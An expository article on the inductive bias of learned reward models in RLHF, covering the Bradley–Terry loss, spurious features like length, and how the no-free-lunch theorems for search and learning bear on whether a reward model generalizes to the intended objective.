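# Inductive bias of learned reward models and its match to the intended objective

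## What a reward model learns and what its data leave open

A reward model is a function that gives an AI system's output a numerical score for how good it is. Developers fit this function to human judgements, then train another system to produce outputs that score highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is useful when people can recognize a good output more easily than they can define one. For example, most people can pick the more tactful of two replies, but few could write a formula for tact.

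Developers can collect only so many of these choices, but the reward model has to score every reply the system might produce, and people have judged almost none of those. Its scores on the unjudged replies depend partly on the judgements in the training data and partly on the learner's *inductive bias*, the assumptions by which it extends those judgements to new cases. Two reward models can agree on every judgement in the data and still disagree on many other replies.

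### From comparisons to a score

Lambert (2026) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer first trains a language model to follow users' requests, then collects human comparisons and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimizes the language model on the reward model's scores.

The comparisons come as preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a rater preferred. The chosen response is $y_c$ and the rejected one is $y_r$. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model, called the base model, with one added linear layer. The base model produces a list of numbers at each position in a text, and the added layer converts the list at the last position into a single score, $r(x,y)$.

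Raters supply choices and the network supplies scores, so the method needs a rule connecting the two. It comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Setting $p=e^{r}$ allows scores of any sign and gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

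Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 to 95%. Training then minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the raters' actual choices:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i})-r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score the same, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the data never determine a score's absolute level. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pointed out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

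The last step optimizes the language model, which in this role is the *policy* $\pi$. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before optimization, the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but it does not correct errors in $r$. Optimization also selects responses for their high scores, and these need not resemble the responses that raters compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, has a term for the resulting loss of accuracy: the *reward-model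 generalization gap*, the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's outputs.

### Correct answers that happen to be long

As a toy example, suppose each response to a factual question is either correct ($C=1$) or incorrect ($C=0$), and either long ($L=1$) or short ($L=0$). The developers want correct answers and do not care about length. In every training pair, the rater compared a correct long response with an incorrect short one and chose the correct long one. Three candidate scores behave as follows.

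| Score | Correct long vs. incorrect short (training) | Correct short vs. incorrect long (never seen) |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 1 vs. 0: ranks the pair as the rater did | 1 vs. 0: correct short response wins |
| $L$ | 1 vs. 0: ranks the pair as the rater did | 0 vs. 1: incorrect long response wins |
| $C+L$ | 2 vs. 0: ranks the pair as the rater did | 1 vs. 1: tie |

All three scores fit the pairs perfectly. At this scale $C+L$ has a slightly lower loss, because it scores the preferred response 2 higher rather than 1, but doubling $C$ or $L$ removes the advantage, and multiplying any of the three by a large enough number brings its loss as close to zero as one likes. Even a million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish the scores. The standard check on a trained model, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, would not distinguish them either, because all three would score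 100%. A comparison between a correct short response and an incorrect long one would, but somebody would have to think of collecting it, and real responses differ in far more than two ways.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe such an experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they trained a small neural network to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so three rules solved the task: shape, number of white pixels, and location. People would use shape. The network, in which every unit connected to every pixel, used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved around. They add that a convolutional network trained on the same images and labels could not have taken this shortcut,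 because it applies the same small filters all over an image.

### Inductive bias

Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of inductive bias in 1980. As *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes it, a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Mitchell argued that consistency alone is never enough, because the only generalization that adds nothing to the examples is the list of examples itself, which predicts nothing about new cases. Any learner that makes predictions therefore has an inductive bias. The review adds that having a bias does not guarantee accuracy. At least one generalization consistent with the data always gets every new case wrong, and a learner biased toward it does worse than one that declines to answer.

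A reward model's inductive bias is everything other than the training data that leads the learner to one generalization rather than another. (Geirhos and colleagues also count the training data, but it is more useful to ask what happens once the data are fixed.) The architecture determines which functions of a text the network can compute and which it computes easily. The loss determines which of several well-fitting scores counts as better. The Bradley–Terry loss, for example, keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores grows, long after the model ranks them correctly. Initialization, which for a reward model mostly means the base model's weights, determines the score wherever the data don't influence it. The training procedure (the optimizer, its step size and when training stops) determines which of the many weight settings that fit the data the learner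 reaches.

The toy case illustrates some of these if the score is a weighted sum, $r = w_C C + w_L L$. Every training pair has the same score difference, $w_C + w_L$, so each step of gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount. If $w_C$ and $w_L$ start at $a$ and $b$, they become $a+s$ and $b+s$, where $s$ grows during training. The score difference between a correct short response and an incorrect long one is then $(a+s)-(b+s) = a-b$. Training doesn't change this difference, so initialization alone decides the unseen comparison.

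Suppose instead both weights start at zero, but the network represents length more strongly than correctness, coding a long response as 2 instead of 1. Gradient descent moves the correctness weight to $s$ and the length weight to $2s$. The correct short response scores $s$ and the incorrect long one scores $2 \times 2s = 4s$, so the reward model favours the wrong answer by a wide margin even though the labels are the same. Adam, a popular optimizer that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, would in its idealized form raise both weights equally to $s$. The incorrect response would then score $2s$ against $s$ for the correct one, so the model would still favour the wrong answer, but by less.

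General theorems support this arithmetic. *Separable* data are data that some linear score ranks without error. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that, on such data, gradient descent on the logistic loss (which is the Bradley–Terry loss when applied to score differences) converges to the direction of the maximum-margin solution, the weights that make the smallest lead as large as possible for their Euclidean length. Adam can converge to a different solution. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam reaches the same solution as gradient descent if its update includes a small fixed stabilizing constant, and without the constant it maximizes the margin relative to the largest single weight. These results concern linear scores, so they do not predict what a reward model with billions of weights will do, but they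 show that even a stabilizing constant can determine which generalization a model learns.

### A second use of the term

Some of the literature on reward models uses "inductive bias" differently. Li and colleagues apply it to length, flattery and formatting because these properties correlate with raters' choices but aren't part of response quality. They plausibly attribute the link with length to raters following an instruction to choose the more informative response, since informative responses tend to be longer. A clearer name for such a property is a *spurious feature*. It belongs to the data, whereas inductive bias in Mitchell's sense belongs to the learner. In the toy case, length is a spurious feature because it coincides with correctness, and the learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to learn $L$ rather than $C$.

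This difference affects which remedies work. Li and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry loss and add a penalty on the information that the network's internal representation carries about a named attribute, such as which of two responses is longer. The penalty adds an inductive bias in Mitchell's sense, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. It helps when someone has named the right attribute in advance and the data at least sometimes separate that attribute from quality. In the toy data, correctness and length coincide in every pair, so removing information about length from the representation would also remove information about correctness.

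### The same openness in trained models

Real preference data are more varied than the toy case, but they can still leave the score undetermined. For each model size, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into a reward model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. Their accuracy on held-out data was similar. At the largest size, it was 71.4% for summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% for dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But when the models chose the best of 16 candidate responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose differently more than half the time on both tasks, at every size from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

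Reward models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's top-ranked candidate well below the score that model had given it, so the differing picks were not just harmless choices among equally good candidates. The networks were small by 2026 standards, and the experiment does not show whether much larger ones agree more.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a related result with less room for variation. Its ten reward models shared one frozen base model and the same preference data, and only their scoring layers were trained separately. Across four sets of test prompts, the variance of the ten scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the variance is of raw scores, and some of it may come only from the arbitrary constant that the comparison loss leaves free for each prompt.

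### The problem as stated in 2018

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), largely from DeepMind, proposed training a reward model to learn what a user wants, separately from learning how to achieve it. They observed that a reward function that produces acceptable behaviour certainly exists, since a trivial one gives reward only when the system's history belongs to the set of acceptable histories. With unlimited data from the right distribution, a large enough model could learn this function, even if only as a lookup table. But labelling budgets are finite, and the model must also be accurate about situations the system has never visited, so that it can steer the system away from bad ones beforehand.

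Leike and colleagues argue that developers cannot train a reward model on all possible outcomes, so it has to generalize appropriately from the data it gets, and that this may need non-standard inductive biases. They cite convolutional networks as a precedent, because built-in spatial invariance let these networks far outperform plain ones in vision. They also warn that the usual activation functions extend a score in a straight line far beyond the data.

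They hoped that a system that has learned to be effective at broad real-world tasks might already have concepts close to what users intend, such as fairness or cooperation, so that a modest amount of feedback could be enough to point to them. They also worried that a system without human inductive biases might solve its tasks in surprising ways, as image classifiers do when an imperceptible change to a picture flips their answer. More labels alone might not fix this. The paper has no experiment that varies the inductive bias of a reward model, but it reproduces a comparison across nine Atari games, in which the learned reward tracked the true score well in some games, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout.

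### Whose objective

Here, "appropriately" means in line with the *intended objective*, the scoring or ranking that the designers or raters would endorse and that the reward model should reproduce. Leike and colleagues deliberately left aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them. These questions matter because a single Bradley–Terry score treats all disagreement as noise around one true preference. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) criticizes this assumption, arguing that people often disagree because their values differ.

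Raters may sometimes have no settled preference for a reward model to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often construct an answer on the spot, and that a word like "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority judgement of whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time, or 74% where they had first judged one response much better. The sample was small (75 comparisons), and the responses differed in how they used personal information, and preferences about this may be unusually unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements probably reflect stable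 preferences, particularly where one response is clearly better.

Preference labels may not determine the objective even when raters are perfectly stable. In the toy case, a rater who cares only about correctness would label every training pair the same way as one who cares only about thoroughness and judges it by length. Length is a spurious feature if the designers agree with the first rater and part of the intended objective if they agree with the second, but the preference pairs don't contain that information.

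## The no-free-lunch theorems for search and the structure of cost functions

In the toy example of correct and long answers, the learner's inductive bias alone determined how the reward model ranked pairs that no rater had seen. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no inductive bias is better than the rest if every possible objective counts equally. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves such a theorem for search, the task of finding a good point when the only way to learn a point's value is to evaluate it. The search theorem is the easiest to follow, and the theorem for learning, which covers reward models, has much the same structure.

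### Search problems and search algorithms

The theorems assume a finite set $X$ of candidate points, called the *search space*, and a finite set $Y$ of possible values. A *cost function* $f$ assigns a value in $Y$ to each point in $X$, so there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ cost functions. Assuming finite sets is a mild restriction, because computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits.

A search algorithm gets information about $f$ only by evaluating it, one point at a time. After $m$ evaluations it has a sample, an ordered list of $m$ points and their values. Formally, the algorithm is a rule that maps each possible sample to the next point, which must be one it has not yet evaluated. Hill climbing (moving to the best neighbouring point) and genetic algorithms (recombining the best points so far) both fit this definition if they record the points they have evaluated. Branch and bound does not, because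 it uses the costs of partial solutions.

Wolpert and Macready ban revisiting and count only distinct evaluations because many real programs waste evaluations by evaluating the same point twice. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009), a later paper on realistic algorithms, shows that the ban is essential to the result because revisiting breaks a condition the theorem needs.

A *performance measure* $\Phi$ is any function of the sequence of values in the sample, such as the lowest value so far, so clock time does not qualify.

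### Performance as an inner product

Someone choosing an algorithm rarely knows which $f$ it will face. The distribution $P(f)$, the prior over problems, gives the probability of each cost function in the situations where the algorithm will run. $P(f)$ is useful even when $f$ is known. For example, a person who runs the same program on every travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) acts as if they knew only that $f$ belongs to that class.

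Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, derives the link between $P(f)$ and performance in two steps. Let $d$ be the sequence of values that algorithm $A$ obtains in $m$ evaluations. Performance depends only on $d$, so the probability of reaching performance $\phi$ is

$$P(\phi \mid A,m)=\sum_{d} P(d\mid A,m)\,\delta\big(\phi,\Phi(d)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. The sequence depends in turn on which function the algorithm faces:

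$$P(d\mid A,m)=\sum_f P(d\mid f,A,m)\,P(f).$$

This step assumes that the choice of algorithm doesn't affect which problem turns up. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$P(\phi\mid A,m)=\sum_f P(f)\,D_A(f),\qquad D_A(f)=\sum_d P(d\mid f,A,m)\,\delta\big(\phi,\Phi(d)\big).$$

$D_A(f)$ is the probability that $A$ reaches performance $\phi$ on $f$, which is always 0 or 1 for a deterministic algorithm. It doesn't depend on how common $f$ is. $P(f)$ is the probability of encountering $f$, whichever algorithm is used. The overall probability that $A$ reaches $\phi$ is the inner product of the two, $\sum_f D_A(f)P(f)$.

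### The same total for every algorithm

The theorem concerns the sum of $P(d\mid f,A,m)$ over all functions. For a deterministic algorithm, this sum is the number of functions on which it obtains the sequence $d$. The proof is a count of these functions by induction on the number of evaluations.

The algorithm's first point is fixed, since it has no data yet. Whatever that point is, exactly $|Y|^{|X|-1}$ functions have a given value there, because the values at all other points are free. Now suppose the algorithm has evaluated $m$ points. The functions that agree with its sample number $|Y|^{|X|-m}$, and they take every combination of values at the unvisited points. The next point is one of those, so the functions split evenly among the possible next values, again whichever point the algorithm picks. Hence

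$$\sum_f P(d\mid f,A,m)=|Y|^{|X|-m}$$

for every algorithm $A$ and every sequence $d$. Since every performance measure is a function of $d$, the total performance over all functions is also the same for every algorithm. Randomized algorithms obey the theorem too.

It follows that an algorithm that beats random search on some functions must lose to it on the others by the same total amount. Wolpert gives the example of two algorithms searching for low values, one that moves downhill and one that moves uphill. In total, the uphill algorithm beats the downhill one by as much as it loses to it.

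Even if two algorithms have equal total performance across all cost functions, one could beat the other badly on a few functions and lose narrowly on many. Wolpert and Macready constructed a case with three points and three values in which one algorithm leads by 2 on some function, but the other never does. They knew little about how common such asymmetries are, and in 2020 Wolpert was still speculating that they might justify some widely used methods.

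### Three points and two values

Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, $a$, $b$ and $c$. There are eight such functions, each written here as its values at $a$, $b$ and $c$ in order. An algorithm evaluates two points and succeeds if it finds a 1. One algorithm evaluates $c$ and then $b$, and another evaluates $a$ and then $b$.

| Function | Never decreases from $a$ to $c$ | $c$, then $b$ | $a$, then $b$ |
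|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | fails | fails |
| 001 | yes | succeeds | fails |
| 011 | yes | succeeds | succeeds |
| 111 | yes | succeeds | succeeds |
| 010 | no | succeeds | succeeds |
| 100 | no | fails | succeeds |
| 101 | no | succeeds | succeeds |
| 110 | no | succeeds | succeeds |

Both algorithms succeed on 6 of the 8 functions, as the theorem requires. With $m=2$, each of the four possible sequences (00, 01, 10 and 11) occurs for $2^{3-2}=2$ functions, and only 00 is a failure. Adapting to the observed values doesn't help. For example, an algorithm that starts at $b$, then goes to $c$ after a 0 and to $a$ after a 1, also succeeds on 6.

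The algorithms perform differently on subsets of the functions. On the four functions that never decrease from $a$ to $c$, starting at $c$ succeeds on 3 and starting at $a$ succeeds on 2. On the other four, starting at $c$ succeeds on 3 and starting at $a$ succeeds on 4. If values are known never to decrease from $a$ to $c$, it makes sense to start at $c$, although this does worse on the other functions.

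The two algorithms' columns differ only at 001 and 100, so their inner products with $P$, which are their probabilities of success, differ by $P(001)-P(100)$. The first algorithm is therefore preferable exactly when $P(001)>P(100)$. If each non-decreasing function has probability 0.2 and each of the others 0.05, the first succeeds with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.60.

### Alignment

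Wolpert and Macready interpret the formula geometrically. Each cost function is an axis, so the example has eight axes. The prior is a vector with components $P(f)$, and each algorithm is a vector with components $D_A(f)$. An algorithm performs well when its vector is *aligned* with the prior's, meaning that the two point in nearly the same direction.

The uniform prior lies along the diagonal, at equal angles to all the axes. In the example, every algorithm's vector has six 1s and two 0s, so the vectors all have the same length and lie on a cone at 30° to the diagonal. Geometrically, the theorem is that algorithms differ only in the direction they lean away from the diagonal. The prior spread evenly over the four non-decreasing functions makes an angle of about 52° with the algorithm that starts at $c$ and 66° with the one that starts at $a$.

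Specialized algorithms can work well without contradicting the theorem when they are aligned with the problems they are used on. Wolpert presumes that the thousands of person-years spent on the travelling salesman problem have produced algorithms aligned with the problems researchers care about, although no one has written down the corresponding $P(f)$. Even when $P(f)$ is known, finding the best algorithm for it is often very hard.

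### When equality holds over fewer functions

The original theorem averages over all functions, including vast numbers with no pattern. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved exactly which smaller sets of functions it also holds for. When the functions in a set $F$ are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally over $F$, on every performance measure, if and only if $F$ is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling the values of any function in $F$ among the points always gives a function in $F$.

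The three functions with a single 1 (001, 010 and 100) form a closed set, and every algorithm finds the 1 within two evaluations on two of them. The non-decreasing functions do not form a closed set, because swapping the values at $a$ and $c$ turns 001 into 100, which decreases. The smallest closed set that contains all four non-decreasing functions is the full set of eight.

Closed sets are rare. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted them with the help of histograms, where a function's histogram records how many points take each value. Two functions can be shuffled into each other exactly when they have the same histogram, so a closed set must contain either all the functions with a given histogram or none of them. Three points and two values allow four histograms (zero, one, two or three 1s), which gives $2^4-1=15$ non-empty closed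 sets out of $2^8-1=255$. In general there are

$$2^{\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}}-1 \quad\text{closed sets out of}\quad 2^{|Y|^{|X|}}-1 .$$

With eight points and two values, the fraction is already about $4\times10^{-75}$. (The paper prints a far smaller number, which seems to be a slip, since it does not follow from the formula.)

The rarity of sets closed under permutation doesn't show that the sets people care about aren't closed, so they also argued from structure. Suppose some points are neighbours and others are not, and no function in the set jumps between neighbours by the largest difference found in the set. Shuffling the values of a function with that largest difference can put its two extremes on neighbouring points. The new function is outside the set, so the set is not closed. A similar argument works if every function has fewer local minima than the maximum its values allow.

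A class of cost functions can fail to be closed under permutation without much practical consequence. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) shows that sums of two-variable terms are not closed under permutation, but calls the resulting guarantee, that some two algorithms differ on some performance measure, rather weak. The guarantee doesn't identify the better algorithm or the size of the gap. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) found that groups of algorithms differed in efficiency on small sets of binary functions.

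If a set of cost functions is closed under permutation and each function has exactly $n$ optimal points in the search space $X$, any algorithm needs an average of $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$ evaluations to find one (Igel and Toussaint, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*). With a million points and one optimum, this is about half a million evaluations.

The same paper drops the assumption that all functions are equally likely. All algorithms then perform equally if and only if any two functions with the same histogram have the same probability. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose $f$ and $g$ have the same histogram but different probabilities. One algorithm evaluates every point in a fixed order. Another evaluates the points in an order that produces the same sequence of values on $g$ as the first obtains on $f$. Let the performance measure be 1 if an algorithm obtains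 exactly that sequence and 0 otherwise. The first algorithm succeeds with probability $P(f)$ and the second with $P(g)$, so their expected performance differs. In the three-point example, $f$ and $g$ are 001 and 100. A distribution picked at random satisfies the condition with probability zero.

The reason for equal performance is easier to see in a special case from Toussaint's lecture slides *No Free Lunch* (2024), where the values at different points are independent draws from one distribution. The value at any unvisited point then has the same distribution, whatever the algorithm has already seen. Igel and Toussaint's weaker condition allows the data to carry information about unvisited points, as when a 1 at $a$ rules out a 1 anywhere else. But the information is the same for every unvisited point, so there is never a reason to visit one before another. Toussaint calls the theorem almost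 trivial and says the hard part is deciding what to make of it.

### Bias towards a target

The theorems so far compare averages. In *The Famine of Forte*, Montañez (2016) asked instead how many problems an algorithm can be good at. In his framework, a search problem has a search space $\Omega$, a target set $T$ of acceptable elements, and an information resource $F$, which can be any data that guide the search. Learning fits this description if $\Omega$ is the set of hypotheses the learner could adopt, $T$ contains those with low error, and $F$ is the training data together with a way to compute each hypothesis's loss on them.

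At each step the algorithm forms a probability distribution over $\Omega$ from what it has seen so far and draws an element from it. Its success rate $q$ is the average probability that a draw lands in the target. Uniform random sampling succeeds with probability $p=|T|/|\Omega|$. Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, define an algorithm's bias towards a fixed target as the difference between the two, averaged over the data sets it might receive:

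$$\text{Bias}=\mathbb{E}_F[\,q(T,F)\,]-p .$$

Bias in this sense is narrower than Mitchell's inductive bias. It is a number, possibly negative, defined only relative to a target. Bashir, Montañez and colleagues (2020, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Overfitting and Underfitting*) call an algorithm's average distribution over hypotheses, across data sets, its *inductive orientation*. The algorithm's bias towards a target is then the extra probability that its inductive orientation puts on the target, compared with the uniform distribution.

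Suppose 5 of 100 hypotheses are acceptable, so a uniformly random choice succeeds with probability $p=0.05$. A learner that puts a total probability of 0.30 on those five, on average, has a bias of $0.30-0.05=0.25$ towards them. This leaves less probability for the other hypotheses, so the learner's bias towards many other sets of five is negative. Montañez and colleagues prove that the biases towards all targets (possible sets of acceptable hypotheses) of a given size add up to zero. Every hypothesis belongs to the same number of these targets, so moving probability between hypotheses doesn't change the sum.

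The sum limits how many targets one algorithm can favour. The average probability on a target, taken over all targets of the same size, is $p$. By Markov's inequality, the share of targets on which the algorithm puts at least $p+b$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{p+b},$$

and these are the targets towards which its bias is at least $b$. For the learner above, with $b=0.25$, the share is at most one in six.

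A second bound fixes the target and varies the data. The chance that the learner receives data on which its success rate is at least $q_{\min}$ is at most $(p+\text{Bias})/q_{\min}$. The paper's example has $2^{100}$ ways to label 100 items as positive or negative, and assumes that $2^{10}$ of them are acceptable. If the learner has no bias towards these, the chance of data that give it a success rate of at least one half is at most $2^{-89}$. The figure of $2^{10}$ is low for the example's standard of fewer than 10% errors. About $2^{41}$ labellings meet that standard, which raises the bound to $2^{-58}$, but the argument still holds.

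The data can help only as far as they carry information about the target. Montañez bounds the success rate, averaged over targets and data, by

$$q\le\frac{I(T;F)+D(P_T\,\|\,U_T)+1}{-\log_2 p},$$

where $I(T;F)$ is the number of bits the data carry about the target and $D$ measures how far the distribution of targets is from uniform. Suppose $p=2^{-90}$ and all targets are equally likely, so that $D=0$. If the data carry 8 bits about the target, the success rate is at most 0.1, and a rate of one half requires at least 44 bits.

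A strong bias also narrows what a learner can produce. Bashir and colleagues restate the result that a learner's bias towards any target is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is now the divergence of the inductive orientation from the uniform distribution. A learner that spreads its probability almost evenly over all hypotheses therefore can't strongly favour any target, including the right one.

### Whether practitioners can ignore the theorems

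McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, accepts the mathematics but disputes its relevance to metaheuristics, which are general-purpose search methods such as genetic algorithms. Researchers often read the theorems as a reason to tailor a new algorithm to each application, and McDermott thinks this confuses an application area with a set of functions. Routing problems and scheduling problems can both be small parts of much larger closed sets, so one algorithm could beat random search on all of them and do worse than random search on functions that nobody wants to optimize. McDermott thinks generic algorithms are already specialized in this way, because researchers kept the ones that worked.

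He supports this with real problem classes that are not closed under permutation. One example is a travelling salesman problem with six cities, where the shortest tour has length 6 and the longest 32. Suppose we swap the lengths of these two tours and leave the others unchanged. The tour that now has length 32 has six near neighbours, each made by exchanging two adjacent cities, and all six have length 8. No set of distances between the cities can produce these lengths, because adding up the equations shows that six of the distances would have to total $-40$. The shuffled function is therefore not a travelling salesman problem, and the theorem doesn't limit how well an algorithm can do on actual travelling salesman problems.

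McDermott doesn't rely on the rarity of closed sets. The problems people care about are not a random selection from all possible sets, so the fraction of sets that are closed is weak evidence about them. The same objection applies to the claim that a random distribution violates Igel and Toussaint's condition with probability one.

He replaces rarity with an assumption about the world, which he bases on the *anthropic principle* that the universe must be one in which observers could arise. Evolution works only if small changes to an organism tend to have small effects on its survival. If the world had no exploitable regularities, there would be nobody to pose optimization problems, so we can expect the problems we meet to have structure.

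Montañez and colleagues regard McDermott's criticism as less relevant to their results, because they count favourable problems instead of averaging over all problems, and their bounds hold for sets that are not closed under permutation. This only partly answers him, because the bound $p/(p+b)$ is taken over all targets of a given size, and most of those are as patternless as the functions he dismisses. An algorithm may favour only one target in a billion and still favour every target that people have in practice. The bound for a fixed target, $(p+\text{Bias})/q_{\min}$, holds for any collection of data sets, but it is large and rules out very little if the algorithm is strongly biased towards the target.

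Wolpert answers arguments like McDermott's, though he does not name him. A non-uniform $P(f)$ does not by itself show which algorithm to use. To prove this, he averages over all priors $P(f)$ instead of over functions. By symmetry, this average gives every function the same total weight, so the calculation reduces to the original theorem. If one algorithm does better than another on some set of priors, it does correspondingly worse on the rest. In the three-point example, almost every prior makes $P(001)$ and $P(100)$ unequal, but knowing only that they are unequal does not show whether to start at $c$ or at $a$.

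Structure alone does not guarantee that a search algorithm will do well, either. McDermott describes a trap made by swapping the best and worst values of a well-behaved function. The result is almost as simple to describe as the original, but it misleads an algorithm that moves towards good points. He replies that such functions rarely come up in practice, which is plausible, but this is an empirical claim that no theorem establishes.

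Wolpert and Macready's position is compatible with McDermott's on most points. They wrote that the choice of an algorithm is justified only if the structure of the problems is known and built into the algorithm. McDermott objects that an algorithm's performance doesn't depend on what its user knows. He is right, but Wolpert and Macready are also right about justification, because a user who can't describe the problems' structure has no argument that the algorithm will keep working, even if it will. McDermott himself says that a claim of good performance on new problems needs its own support.

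The anthropic principle supplies only part of that support, because it gives a reason to expect regularities but not to expect that they match a particular algorithm. For travelling salesman problems, decades of results provide evidence of that match. In the toy reward-model example, correctness and length are both simple, regular objectives, so the principle gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

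## What the no-free-lunch theorem for learning says about reward models

A search algorithm chooses which points to evaluate, whereas a learner usually receives a fixed set of examples and has to guess the rest of the function. Wolpert (1996) proved a no-free-lunch theorem for learners in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, a year before the one for search. Roughly, for any two learners A and B, there are as many targets on which A makes fewer errors on new cases as targets on which B does.

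### The theorem in terms of preferences

The theorem concerns functions that assign a label to each input. It applies to reward models if each input is a prompt with two responses and its label is the better response.

| Term in the theorem | Meaning for a reward model |
|---|---|
| Target $f$ | The intended objective: the better response in every possible pair |
| Training set $d$ | The preference pairs with the raters' labels |
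| Hypothesis $h$ | The learned reward: the response it scores higher in every possible pair |
| $P(h\mid d)$ | The probability that training on these labels produces each possible reward model |
| $P(f\mid d)$ | The probability of each possible intended objective, given these labels |
| Off-training-set error | The share of unlabelled pairs on which the reward model picks the wrong response |

$P(h\mid d)$ reflects the learner's whole inductive bias. It is a distribution because training is partly random, and the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained from different random seeds were in effect draws from such a distribution. $P(f\mid d)$ does not depend on the learner. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to $P(d\mid f)\,P(f)$, where $P(d\mid f)$ describes how raters label pairs when the objective is $f$, and $P(f)$ is the prior over problems.

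Wolpert shows that these two distributions together determine how well a learner generalizes. The expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid d]=\sum_h\sum_f P(h\mid d)\,P(f\mid d)\,C(f,h,d),$$

where $C(f,h,d)$ is the off-training-set error of $h$ when the target is $f$. As in search, the learner does well when the two distributions line up, which here means that it tends to produce hypotheses that agree with the probable targets.

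The toy example illustrates this with one comparison between a correct short response and an incorrect long one. Let $p$ be the probability, given the labels, that the designers want the correct response to win, and let $q$ be the probability that the learner produces a reward model that picks it. The reward model is wrong with probability $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$. If $p=0.95$, it is wrong 14% of the time when $q=0.9$ and 86% of the time when $q=0.1$. If $p=0.5$, it is wrong half the time for every learner.

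### Why all learners are equal on average

The theorem extends the case $p=0.5$ to every unlabelled pair at once. If the raters make no mistakes and $u$ pairs have no label, then $2^u$ targets agree with the labels. Half of these targets favour each response on any unlabelled pair, so either choice by the learner is wrong for half of them. The learner's error on the unlabelled pairs, averaged over these targets, is therefore one half.

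The spread of errors is also the same for every learner. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with eight kinds of bowls of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. After someone has tasted six, there are four ways the other two could taste. Every learner predicts both correctly in one case, only one correctly in two cases, and neither correctly in the last. Fitting the six known bowls perfectly is no evidence about the other two unless one assumes something about the world, as Wolpert proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*.

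*The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) sets out the conditions under which the theorem holds. The error must exclude the training set, because otherwise a learner that memorizes the training labels has an advantage over one that ignores them. Each label must depend only on the target's value for that input, and the selection of inputs must not depend on the target's values for inputs left out of the training set. If developers threw out every pair in which a short response won, for example, the missing pairs would be evidence about the target.

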